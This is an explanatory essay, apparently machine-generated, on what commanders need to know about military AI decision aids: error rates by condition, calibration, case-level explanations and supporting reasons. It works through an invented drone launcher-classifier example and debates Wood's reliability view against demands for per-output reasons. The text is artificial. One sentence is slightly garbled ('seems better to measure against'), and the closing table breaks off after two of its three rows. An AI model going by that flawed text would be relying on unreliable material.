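# Knowing When a Military Decision Aid Fails and Knowing Why It Gave an Answer

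## Three kinds of knowledge about a decision aid

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives an officer a label, a ranking, a plan or an assessment, which the officer may accept or reject. Some aids pick out vehicles in drone footage, and others rank targets or compare courses of action. Older aids follow rules that engineers wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from many examples, and those rules are usually too numerous and complex for anyone to read. The officer who approves an output is still responsible for what happens next. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about how much that officer must know about the system.

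A commander with a few minutes to approve or refuse a strike on a flagged vehicle might ask how the system works, how often it gets such vehicles wrong, or why it flagged this one. People often group these questions together. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as parts of transparency. Yet answering any one of the commander's questions can leave the other two unanswered.

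Mechanism knowledge is knowledge of how the aid works in general: its inputs, training data, design and method. The reliability envelope is the set of conditions under which the aid has a known and acceptable error rate. A case-level explanation is an account of why the aid produced a particular output.

### A test on 2,000 vehicles

This example and its numbers are invented. An aid processes images from a drone and labels each vehicle as a missile launcher or something else. Before the army fields it, a test team runs it on 2,000 images of vehicles whose identity the team already knows, and counts the wrong labels.

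| Conditions | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert by day | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Towns by day | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Night | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| All cases | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |

The 9% is an average that depends on how many images of each kind the testers included. Night images make up a fifth of the test and account for more than half of the errors. If the team had taken half its images at night and a quarter in each daytime setting, the same aid would have had an error rate of 15.5%. Night is a failure region in this test, meaning a set of conditions that someone can describe in advance and in which the error rate is much higher than elsewhere. A commander who has only the overall figure does not know that this region exists.

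### What the commander knows about one lorry

Now the aid flags a lorry that stands beside a warehouse on the edge of a town, at night.

With mechanism knowledge, the commander might know that the aid is a neural network, a program made up of many simple units whose connections are tuned by training. She might know that it learned from photographs of launchers on exercise, and that it takes only images, so its label doesn't reflect any radio intercepts or intelligence reports. She might also know that it has two labels and no way to abstain, so it must assign one of them even to a fuel tanker under a tarpaulin. All of this is useful, but she can't work out from it how likely a label is to be correct.

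Knowing how a decision aid works can still alert an officer to possible errors before anyone has measured them. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2025) discusses systems that learn to make better choices step by step from little data. These systems often rely on a Gaussian process, a statistical technique for making educated guesses, which usually assumes that small changes in the inputs lead to small changes in the outcome. Military operations do not reliably behave that way. A staff officer who knows about this assumption has reason to be wary wherever the loss of one bridge would overturn the whole plan.

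She also does not need to understand the system as an engineer would. Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, wants a ban on systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. It asks that a commander know what will fall within a weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody means to hit, but it does not ask operators to be programmers.

Suppose instead that the commander has the test table. She knows that the aid is wrong 25% of the time at night, but not whether it is wrong about this lorry. She also does not know the chance that the flag is false, because the 25% combines ordinary lorries that the aid took for launchers with launchers that it missed, and the share of false flags also depends on how common launchers are in the area. The table also has no row for towns at night. If the testers took all their night images in open desert, the error rate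 for a lorry beside a warehouse may be higher than 25%.

From a case-level explanation, she learns that the label depended on a long cylinder lying along the lorry's bed. When an analyst blanks out the cylinder in the image, the label changes. She now knows which part of the image to examine, but not how often cylinders mislead the aid. She could collect a hundred such explanations without learning that, unless somebody also checked which of the labels were right.

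Many aids print a confidence beside the label. This number is an estimate of how often such labels are correct, though it is easily mistaken for an explanation. An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the outputs it marks 80% are correct. If the launcher aid printed 91% beside all 2,000 of its labels, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, since 1,820 of them are right. But 91% would be too low in the desert by day, where the aid is right 98% of the time, and far too high at night, when it is right 75% of the time. So a commander who hears that the aid is "well calibrated" still has to ask under what conditions. Calibration belongs with the reliability envelope, even though the confidence appears next to a single case.

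### How they come apart

The test team in the example gave the aid images and compared its labels with the truth, without examining its internal workings. An army can therefore measure a reliability envelope for a system that nobody understands. This matters because many military decision aids are opaque. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, calls a system opaque when its computational complexity keeps people from fully knowing the internal factors that determine its decisions. People can observe the inputs and outputs of such a "black box" but not the process between them.

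How opaque a system is also depends on who is trying to understand it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because a given user lacks the skill or time to work through them, from systems that are opaque in principle, which nobody can understand, including their developers. They think nearly all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Military users also face secrecy. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* says that the workings of targeting systems will probably remain highly classified, and that few outsiders would have the technical background to follow them anyway. It regards the mismatch between how neural networks and human minds process information as the hardest obstacle, because neither publishing the workings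 nor training people removes it.

Conversely, a developer can know how an aid was built without knowing when it fails or why it gave a particular answer. She could know the launcher aid's design, data and training procedure in full and have no idea how it performs at night, because nobody has tested it then. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the procedures used to train deep neural networks are powerful, but nobody can guarantee beforehand that they will work on a new problem. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) observes that an engineer can always print out every weight and activation in a network, but that for all but trivial problems the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. A commander given such a printout for the lorry would have the entire cause of its label but still not understand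 why the aid chose it.

Researchers make a related distinction between global and local explanations. A global explanation describes how a model treats its inputs in general, whereas a local one covers a single input, or inputs very close to it. A linear model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its weights give a global explanation because they apply to every case. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most change the output if they changed, is local. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. If a map highlights the cylinder on this lorry, the commander therefore cannot infer that the aid relies on cylinders in general.

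These kinds of knowledge are still related. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less at risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment and died less often. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that had protected them, and the predictions would have failed. Finding this problem required knowing what the model had learned, because the pattern held in past records and counting errors on them would not have exposed it.

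Sheh and Monteath give a military version, in which an autonomous system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features of the image led to the error and how training had produced it, because the training might suggest where else the system would make the same error. Here mechanism knowledge helps to draw the envelope, or at least helps testers decide where to look next.

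### Explanations and supporting reasons

The word "why" is ambiguous in a second way. It can refer to a case-level explanation, which identifies what caused the system to produce the label, or to supporting reasons, which are evidence about the world that bears on whether the label is right, whatever caused it. For the lorry, supporting reasons might be an intercepted radio call, a report that the vehicle left a missile depot an hour ago, or a second drone's image of the arm that raises the missile.

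A correct explanation of why the aid gave a label doesn't guarantee that the label is true. Suppose the aid did react to the cylinder, but the cylinder is a length of drainpipe. A label can also be true when the explanation gives the commander no good reason to believe it. Suppose the aid reacted to churned mud around the wheels, because the launchers in its training photographs mostly stood on muddy exercise grounds, and the second drone confirms that the lorry is a launcher.

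She can often do without the explanation. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no further action. The reviewer can do this without knowing what in the training data or the learned patterns caused the flag. This works only if such footage exists and someone has time to watch it, which may not be the case for a lorry at night.

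Still, an explanation can change how much weight the output deserves. A commander who learns about the mud should treat the flag as evidence of little beyond mud and rely on the second drone alone. An explanation that picks out the cylinder shows her where in the image to look for reasons that might support the flag. Some displays both explain the output and give reasons to believe it. Lipton mentions a diagnostic model that could point to similar cases to support its diagnosis, and the launcher aid might likewise show the five training images that its network places nearest to the lorry. Which images are nearest is partly a fact about the network, but if the five vehicles share the lorry's wheelbase and cab, the commander can weigh the resemblance for herself.

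When she asks a human analyst why he thinks the lorry is a launcher, he will almost certainly give supporting evidence: it has a raising arm, and it came from the depot. He could not describe what his neurons did. Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain by another. So asking a machine to "give its reasons" as a staff officer does could mean asking for evidence, which an aid might supply without reporting anything about its own workings. It could also mean asking what caused its answer, which the staff officer does not report either.

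### Earlier ways of dividing the subject

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model after it has produced its output. Transparency roughly corresponds to mechanism knowledge, and much of post-hoc explanation to case-level explanation. The reliability envelope appears elsewhere in his paper, in a discussion of trust, where he says that people may care "for which examples" a model is right as well as how often. If a model tends to be right and wrong on the same cases as people, handing over control shouldn't be expected to make results worse. If it fails on cases that people get right, human supervision may always be worth keeping. By this standard, the 25% at night means little until someone has shown the same 400 images to trained analysts and seen which ones they get wrong.

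*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020), which is about scientific computing, divides knowledge of the machinery more finely. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Creel's example of a problem with a particular run is a telescope hanging from a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Nobody would find that fault by studying the algorithm. Dust on the drone's lens would be the equivalent for the launcher aid.

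Functional and structural transparency are both forms of mechanism knowledge. Run transparency is closer to a case-level explanation, though a full record of a run may not show which part of it made the difference. Creel calls the three forms "dissociable", meaning that a person can have each without the others, and argues that understanding single predictions cannot replace understanding the whole model. None of the three is knowledge of a reliability envelope. Creel grants that a system's record of success matters in judging it, but she argues against philosophers who would accept that record and give up on transparency when opacity cannot be eliminated. The same disagreement appears in the military debate.

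The military debate has mostly used two other terms, predictability and understandability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines both: an AI system should do what people expect, and do it "for intelligible reasons". UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, notes "significant ambiguity" about what the two terms mean. For example, anyone with the table can predict that the launcher aid will make about 25 errors in every 100 night images like those in the test, but nobody can predict which 25. An aid that labelled every covered lorry a launcher would be predictable in every case, but worthless. Predictability therefore overlaps with the reliability envelope but is not the same, and understandability, on a natural reading, includes both mechanism knowledge and case-level explanation.

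The rest of the debate involves three views of what a commander needs to know. Some think it is enough to know when a system works and when it fails, as Wood does for simpler autonomous weapons. Others think a commander needs reasons for each output, and a third group thinks the law requires a minimum of both. The three groups disagree about whether anyone can identify, before a war, the conditions in which a system will fail, whether an error rate can justify a single decision, whether explanations accurately describe what the system did, which kind of knowledge helps people catch errors, and what would count as failure when the output is a plan rather than a label.

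## The view that knowing when a system fails is enough

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes about military technology, has made the fullest case that a soldier can use a system responsibly without knowing why it does what it does. He began his 2024 argument with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each one. Armies have had such weapons for decades, and most of these weapons contain little or no AI. His examples include missiles that home in on radio emissions from radar stations and jammers, and close-in weapon systems, which defend against missiles and identify threats mainly by speed and heading.

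He argues that a soldier needs to be able to predict what a weapon like this will do in the place where she plans to use it. If she knows when it works and when it doesn't, and acts on that knowledge, this "will suffice for the ethical and legal use of these systems". Knowing the reasons behind its targeting might help her learn its limits faster. But weapons training teaches soldiers when a weapon works, and nobody expects it to teach them how to design or repair one.

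### A weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm vehicles. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites. On farmland, she can restrict launches to night, when the farmers are at home and the enemy's tanks are still in the field. She can also limit the area and hours in which it operates, switch on a camera as an extra sensor, or load a list of markings it must not strike. Wood compares the weapon to a grenade, which can't discriminate at all, so the soldier must decide beforehand whether to throw it into a particular building.

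The officer never learns why the weapon picked a given vehicle, but she knows some conditions in which it fails and avoids them. This works because she can describe those conditions by places and times that she controls, and because somebody identified them before she launched. Whether testers can find such conditions in advance for systems that learn from data is a separate dispute. She also knows something about how the weapon works. Because it listens for heavy engines, she can work out that a bulldozer is a risk before anyone has fired the weapon near one.

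Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, checking new weapons against the law and setting them to err toward missing real targets rather than hitting wrong ones. An army with other priorities could know exactly when the weapon fails and launch it anyway.

### Explanations in combat

Opaque systems are harder for this view. A system that has learned from data will meet situations its training didn't include, and it may do something new. Holland Michel, in the UNIDIR study, imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who send it in can't say exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is down there. Wood replies that the same is true of a human scout, and even of a simple program in which every input has one fixed output. He cares whether people can predict what the system will do given a particular input.

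He doesn't think opacity is always a problem. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition linked to a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, AI pilots reliably beat humans in several areas of close air combat. Nobody could fully explain such a system's manoeuvres, but a duel between two fighter jets offers few chances to shoot at the wrong target.

Explanations may not help where mistakes are more likely. If nobody supervises a weapon after launch, nobody will read an explanation it produces in flight. An explanation given before launch would have to cover every angle of approach, temperature and kind of light that might affect the weapon. Wood thinks such a list would be too long to use, or somebody would shorten it and leave out the combination that matters.

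A human who does supervise the system has a similar problem. An explanation short enough to read in combat will probably omit the subtle factors behind the output, while one full enough to expose a fault will be complicated, and soldiers may need to be computer scientists to understand it. A commander with a few minutes can read the launcher aid's explanation, "long cylinder on the lorry's bed", but she won't learn from it that the aid does badly at night.

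A short explanation may still be useful. Knowing about the cylinder may be all she needs to find a supporting reason or see that there isn't one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation that only approximates what a black box did can still improve a physician's working understanding and make the physician and the system more accurate together. So Wood's argument about length is strong if a commander treats the explanation as complete, and much weaker if the commander uses it as a guide to what to look into. Experiments are needed to find out which of these real users do.

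His argument about institutions seems better to me​asure against, because it doesn't depend on how good the explanations are.

Wood expects an army that has systems that explain themselves to conclude that anyone trained on one system can run a similar one, or that a careful reader of explanations doesn't need to know the system well. Explainability would then become a "check box", and the army would field a system that nobody can predict. Wood doesn't give an example of this happening.

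Wood's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system. In 1988 its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and poor cooperation between units, and says that not understanding Aegis's inner processes played no part. The disaster is good evidence that people can make a terrible mistake with a system that engineers could have explained to them, but it is not evidence that explanations would be useless with a system that nobody understands.

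Wood still wants explanations, but mostly for engineers. Explanations help designers find faults and help troubleshooters work out why a system did something unwanted. This division of labour has some appeal, because the commander can benefit from what engineers learn without reading the explanations herself. If an explanation shows that the launcher aid reacts to churned mud, the engineers can retrain it or tell her not to trust it on muddy ground.

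### Weapons and advisers

The argument so far has been about weapons, but Wood thinks decision aids differ greatly from them because they give advice. A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what she has already decided. With a decision aid, the machine's answer comes first and influences what the human thinks afterwards. People also tend to defer to machines, which is known as automation bias. Wood therefore treats AI decision support as the typical "will-offloading" system, though he adds that design and training can change this.

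The view has a serious limit, because its main military defender claims that knowing when a system fails is enough for simpler weapons, and he worries most about the systems that commanders use to choose targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always transfer to other types. The same must be true of defences.

Part of the argument still applies. A commander can treat the launcher aid as the officer treated the anti-tank weapon, and decide in advance when to switch it on. Based on the test table, she might use it in open desert by day but not at night. Because she chooses before the aid produces any output, its output can't sway that choice. But when it flags a vehicle at noon in the desert, she still has to decide about that vehicle, and the table shows only how often the aid is right in those conditions.

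### The argument from medicine

Medicine has long had systems that give advice, so its version of the debate is closer to the commander's situation. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) describes an older expectation that an expert system, or the expert relying on it, should justify a recommendation by showing how it follows from the field's causal knowledge and principles.

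London answers that medicine itself often fails this test. Physicians prescribe lithium although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. He writes that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" are common in medicine. They rest on evidence, such as a trial, that a treatment helps, and this evidence can come long before anyone knows the mechanism. He concludes that accuracy, backed by empirical evidence, should matter most in medical AI too. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* he adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods. If he is right, a hospital that insists on explanations may get less accurate advice.

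Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this view with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. For example, people trust their eyesight without being able to explain how it works. Durán and Jongsma's "computational reliabilism" applies the theory to algorithms. A physician can be justified in believing an output if she has good grounds for thinking that the algorithm is reliable, even if the algorithm isn't transparent. They call these grounds reliability indicators.

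For the launcher aid, it is hard to say which process has to be reliable. It could be the aid's labelling in general, its labelling at night, or its labelling of covered lorries beside warehouses at night, and nobody has measured how reliable it is in that last case. The commander's belief may be justified under one description and not under another. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it arises for reliabilism well outside computing.

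Critics in medicine mostly accept that a black box can be reliable and object to what follows. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point to a gap between epistemic and normative justification, that is, between being entitled to believe something and being entitled to act on it. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, takes up the lithium example directly. He argues that physicians who can't explain their decisions to patients give them less effective and less respectful care, however reliable the system. He would allow black boxes for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose results the physician can confirm independently. *"Just" accuracy?*

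An article on how hospitals allocate scarce resources calls London's point about uncertainty in medicine very relevant, but holds that fair procedure requires explainability in allocation decisions.

Chan's main objection is somewhat weaker for a commander because she has no patient to consult, though she may owe an explanation to superiors or investigators. Under his co-pilot exception, which fits her case well, she may act on an opaque label once the second drone has confirmed it.

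The lithium analogy is weaker than it looks, for reasons largely unrelated to patients' rights. Patients in a drug trial usually resemble those who will later take the drug, but an enemy, unlike an illness, can learn how the aid recognises launchers and change what they look like. A physician can also watch the patient and stop the treatment, which a commander can't do after a strike. And a pill stays the same from year to year, whereas Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version.

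### Opaque people

Defenders of the view also point out that human advisers are opaque. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, observes that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and infers that trust "does not demand transparency". It seems to be a double standard to let a commander act on an analyst's advice but not on a more accurate machine's output because nobody can see inside the machine. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a trade-off in medicine between human decision-makers, who can give explanations, and black boxes, which may be more accurate.

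The usual reply is that people can answer for the reasons they give. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* grants that the brain is a black box and that people explain their decisions after the fact with suspicious ease, but argues that people still differ because one can talk with them and probe their decisions.

Even if the analyst's account of his own mind is unreliable, the conversation may matter because his reasons commit him to something. Suppose he says that the lorry is a launcher because it has a raising arm. The commander can ask whether a crane would look the same. If he calls a lorry without an arm a launcher next week, she can ask what changed. He knows she may ask, so he has a motive to be consistent. An explanation of the aid's output creates no such motive, and the aid may give the next lorry with an arm a different label.

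A defender of the reliability view can reasonably reply that engineers can run the aid on a thousand images of lorries with raising arms and count the results, which they could hardly do with an analyst. That test is probably more useful than the analyst's commitment for predicting what the adviser will do next. But it doesn't provide anyone to hold responsible, and Wood assigns that responsibility to the human who handles the system.

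I think it is fair to say​ that the double-standard argument defeats one demand and leaves another standing.

Nobody expects an analyst to trace the causes of his judgment, so requiring that of a machine would be odd. A commander can still ask either one for supporting reasons.

Some aids now take questions as well. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Palantir says users can ask it in plain English to clarify its outputs. This lets the commander have a kind of conversation with the system, but the system has nothing at stake if its answers are wrong.

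### From lists to handlers

The view changed in two papers from July 2026. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood writes that simple guidelines are enough for systems whose mistakes have minor consequences, but that in war, trust "cannot be boiled down to simple lists of 'dos and don'ts'". He wants soldiers to see themselves as handlers of opaque systems, much like the handler of a combat assault dog. Handlers can't know what a dog is thinking, but a good one can tell when the dog is likely to misbehave.

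Wood had already used his own Labrador, Buddy, to explain why a list falls short. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including one that means Buddy has found food and needs to go on the leash immediately. He could write down that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but a stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with. A table of error rates could leave a commander in a similar position if only an experienced user would notice the signs of trouble.

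Wood's handlers would start working with the system while engineers are still training it. They would see the training data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break the system. They would go with it on deployment, have authority to halt a strike, and take part in repairs afterwards. He hopes this will give them reliable gut feelings, which are quicker to consult than data or explanations.

Wood and Rebera emphasize practical judgment, the ability of an experienced person to see what a situation calls for without following a rule. They treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and overload deplete. They hold that, by default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She may consider it if she expects that she would otherwise exhaust the judgment she needs for later decisions, and if simpler systems and other people can't take on the work. Even then, they say, she ought not to deploy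 it without some minimal understanding of how it functions, which mistakes it might make and how severe they would be.

This concedes a good deal to critics, since a rule against using opaque systems by default is far from the claim that knowing when a system fails is enough. In the handlers paper, Wood also says that handlers won't know when a system is liable to err unless they know what makes it "think" as it does, and he wants them to learn why things went wrong after a failure. In 2024 he had suggested that an animal psychologist would predict a particular dog's behavior far worse than its handler would. In a footnote to the newer paper, he accepts that familiarity may not lead directly to good prediction and that some technical knowledge is necessary.

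He has also softened his view of explanations. He thinks they could improve the predictions of a handler who already knows the system, or could give that handler a false sense of security, and that only empirical research can settle which. Wood and Rebera similarly accept that explainability can help a commander decide what limits to set.

Neither paper concedes that a commander needs an explanation of each output before she acts on it. Wood repeats that a handler doesn't need a mechanistic understanding of why the system does what it does. The familiarity he describes is mostly a more detailed knowledge of the system's failures that the handler carries in her head. So the change helps critics who ask for a minimum understanding of the system but does little for those who want reasons for every output.

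Familiarity needs its own evidence, because people can easily feel that they know a system when they don't. One could test a handler's familiarity by showing her the 400 night images from the launcher test and asking her to pick out the ones that the aid will get wrong. If she finds many more of the 100 errors than she would by chance, she has real knowledge of the aid and not just more confidence. Wood calls his account a sketch and leaves the details to further work with policy-makers and soldiers.

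This approach may work less well with military AI than with dogs. Buddy's owner finds out within a minute whether there was food, but the handler of a targeting aid may never learn what was under the tarpaulin. A retrained model may also no longer behave like the one she knew. Wood himself notes that one AI can run on many platforms, so a single fault can spread across all of them, and that bad data or electronic warfare will cause failures that look nothing like a frightened dog's. He also worries that handlers will grow attached to their machines, and cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

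The commander who approves a strike is often not the aid's handler. Wood and Rebera expect senior commanders to base decisions on a generic understanding of a system, and unit-level officers to consider who on the team knows it best. A commander may therefore receive a label from the aid and a warning from its handler that something seems wrong, even if the handler can't say what. The commander can't inspect the inner workings of either, but she can question the handler and ask how often such warnings have been right.

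## The view that a commander needs reasons for each output

Many people who write about military AI think that a commander shouldn't act on a flag unless someone can tell her why the aid raised it, so they want each output to come with reasons. They tend to run together three arguments, though each supports a different requirement. The first is that a commander who approves outputs without reasons isn't really making the decision. The second is that she can't combine the aid's advice with her own information unless she knows what the advice is based on. The third is that she may know a fact the aid never received, and have no way to tell that the aid lacked it.

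### Whose decision it is

Carroll (2026) writes in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, an article on an Australian Department of Defence website, that military leaders have to justify their decisions to superiors, politicians, the public and history. He describes a soldier whose targeting system flags a building as holding enemy fighters. The system's confidence is high, but the soldier doesn't know whether that confidence came from foot traffic, infrared signatures that the training data linked to hostile forces, or something else. The commander can act on the flag and perhaps save lives, or hold back and perhaps miss a real threat.

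According to the authorship argument, a commander who knows only that the system is usually right can accept or reject its flag, but she can't weigh it or amend it. If the flag turns out to be right, she can't say why. On this view, she contributes only her consent to a decision made in her name.

The claim that a commander needs reasons to weigh an output goes too far. A commander who has only the launcher aid's test table can still weigh its flags, relying on one raised at noon in the desert and treating the same flag at midnight as a hint. She runs into trouble when she has to combine the flag with other evidence, which is a separate problem that requires a different calculation.

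The point about amending is stronger, at least for plans. A label leaves little to amend, since the lorry either is a launcher or isn't. But suppose an aid proposes that a company cross a river at four in the morning, and the commander would rather let her troops sleep until six. If the artillery covering the crossing has to move at five, her change ruins the plan, and she can't tell this from the aid's success rate in exercises. She could enter the new time and ask for another plan, but she could again only accept or reject it. To change the plan herself, she has to know that the crossing time depends on the artillery, which is a fact about the battle that she could learn without learning anything about the software.

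Could she say why the output was right? She could say that the aid had been right in 98 of 100 tests under such conditions and that she knew of nothing against it. This justifies her reliance on the aid. It doesn't tell a subordinate what was wrong with the building. Carroll points to Australian military ethics doctrine, which expects leaders to be able to justify decisions to subordinates, peers and the public, and those people will mostly want to hear about the building. (Whether an error rate can ever justify harm to one particular person is a further dispute.)

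He proposes displaying the features that contributed to the output, such as a vehicle's movements, radio emissions and recent locations, so that commanders can check them against their own understanding. In such a list, the evidence about the vehicle is mostly what makes that check possible. A commander who learns that the aid flagged the building because of foot traffic can ask whether there is a bakery on the ground floor.

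A defender of the reliability view might say that deferring to a good source is itself a decision, and often the best one available. Philosophers argue from track records that if a source reliably does better than you, mixing your own judgment into its verdicts will on average make them worse, so you should replace your reasons with its verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the machine version "AI Preemptionism" and rejects it. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their own reasons into account when it hasn't. He thinks they should treat its output as one reason among others.

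But Lange's own rule is less demanding than that sounds. The user should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the domain for which the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise she defers, just as the preemptionist's user does, except that she has checked for these warnings first.

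Deferring to a decision aid is therefore a decision about whom to trust, and people make such decisions constantly. When a commander follows a meteorologist's forecast, her decision to fly is still her own, because the weather is only one of the things she weighs. The comparison becomes less apt as the aid's output gets closer to the whole decision. If the aid recommends a strike on a building and she adds nothing, little of the decision is hers.

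Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, accept this and think armies will have to live with it. They expect advanced AI to propose strategies that are better than human ones but harder to understand, and commanders to carry them out. Their example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to cut loose from his supply lines and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and the city fell. Sherman knew Grant and had good grounds to trust him. But the example doesn't show that armies can do without a human author for a plan, because Grant could be asked about his and would have had to answer for a disaster. If a commander carries out a machine's plan as Sherman carried out Grant's, nobody has that role.

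Hill and Blair also argue that in fast, AI-enabled warfare people will find it difficult or impossible to verify explanations of the most creative recommendations. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. They treat the delay as a drawback, but whether it was one depends on whether the recommendations were good. The time available also varies. A crew under missile attack has seconds, but an army may watch a building for three days before anyone proposes to strike it, and someone could spend an hour of that time asking what evidence led the system to flag it.

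When there is no time to decide in the moment, a commander can decide beforehand. She might order that in open desert by day, a flag from the aid is enough to send a second drone, but that nobody fires until the second drone confirms. She wrote that rule when she had time to think and can defend it, so the decision is still hers. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* addresses the related worry that an unexplainable output might taint the human decision that relies on it. It holds the State that acquires a system responsible for the system's legal and ethical acceptability, and lets commanders rely on that. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that human agency has to enter at every stage, from before development to review after use, and not only at the end of the targeting process.

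Delegation of this kind needs people who understand the system well enough to write good rules for it. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) is mostly about developing that understanding. Lindelauf and Meerveld, whose warning about the assumption of smooth change comes from the same article, work on data science for the Dutch armed forces. They want companies to let trusted government partners audit proprietary systems, and they want armies to build up their own experts. They treat the level and type of explanation a commander needs as an open question whose answer depends on the operational and legal context. Their argument does not require her to examine the system's workings each time she receives an output. But a State's approval and a well-written rule both concern the system in general, so neither helps her judge tonight's building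 unless the rule sends somebody to look at it.

The general principle behind the authorship argument comes from civilian life. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from cases such as a complex, proprietary scoring model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. Fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't avoid, because they need explanations to follow the rules, contest mistakes and have a say in what the rules are. This right belongs to the people subject to the decisions, such as the teachers. It supports a commander's demand for reasons only indirectly, in that she needs to have reasons before she can give them to the people her decisions affect.

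Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. Some of the duties concern what the decision-maker believes and how she comes to believe it. On this view, a commander would owe the people in the building some attention to the facts about them, even if no one ever asks her for an explanation.

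Both ideas are hard to apply in war, because the people in the building can't appeal before the strike and an army that published its targeting rules would help the enemy evade them. Vredenburgh herself holds that the right exists only where the burden of providing explanations is tolerable. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what its defenders want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. A commander can agree with all of this and still worry about striking one wrong building. She needs a way to catch that mistake, which doesn't require a right to an explanation.

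Vredenburgh asks for the rules that institutions apply and the reasons in favour of them, but denies that people usually need to know the motives behind a particular decision. For a strike, the equivalent is the rule that a building counts as a target if fighters are using it, together with the evidence that they are using this one. The authorship argument is persuasive as a demand for supporting reasons like these, but much less so as a demand to know what happened inside the network.

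### Adding the aid's advice to other evidence

Suppose the aid flags a lorry as a launcher, and an analyst tells the commander that he thinks it is a launcher too. How sure she should be depends on whether he formed his view separately from the aid.

These numbers are invented. Before either report, the commander puts the odds that the lorry is a launcher at 1 to 1. The aid and the analyst each identify 80% of launchers correctly and mistake 20% of other lorries for launchers. A launcher is therefore four times as likely as another lorry to be reported as a launcher, so each such report multiplies her odds by four. If the two sources are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, two such reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

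Now suppose the analyst saw the aid's flag on his screen and passed it on. The commander has then heard one report twice, so the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

In between, the analyst might copy the aid half the time and judge for himself the other half. For 100 lorries, 50 of them launchers, the three cases look like this:

| What the analyst does | Launchers that both call launchers | Other lorries that both call launchers | Chance that a lorry with two such calls is a launcher |
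|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every lorry for himself | 32 | 2 | 94% |
| Copies the aid half the time | 36 | 6 | 86% |
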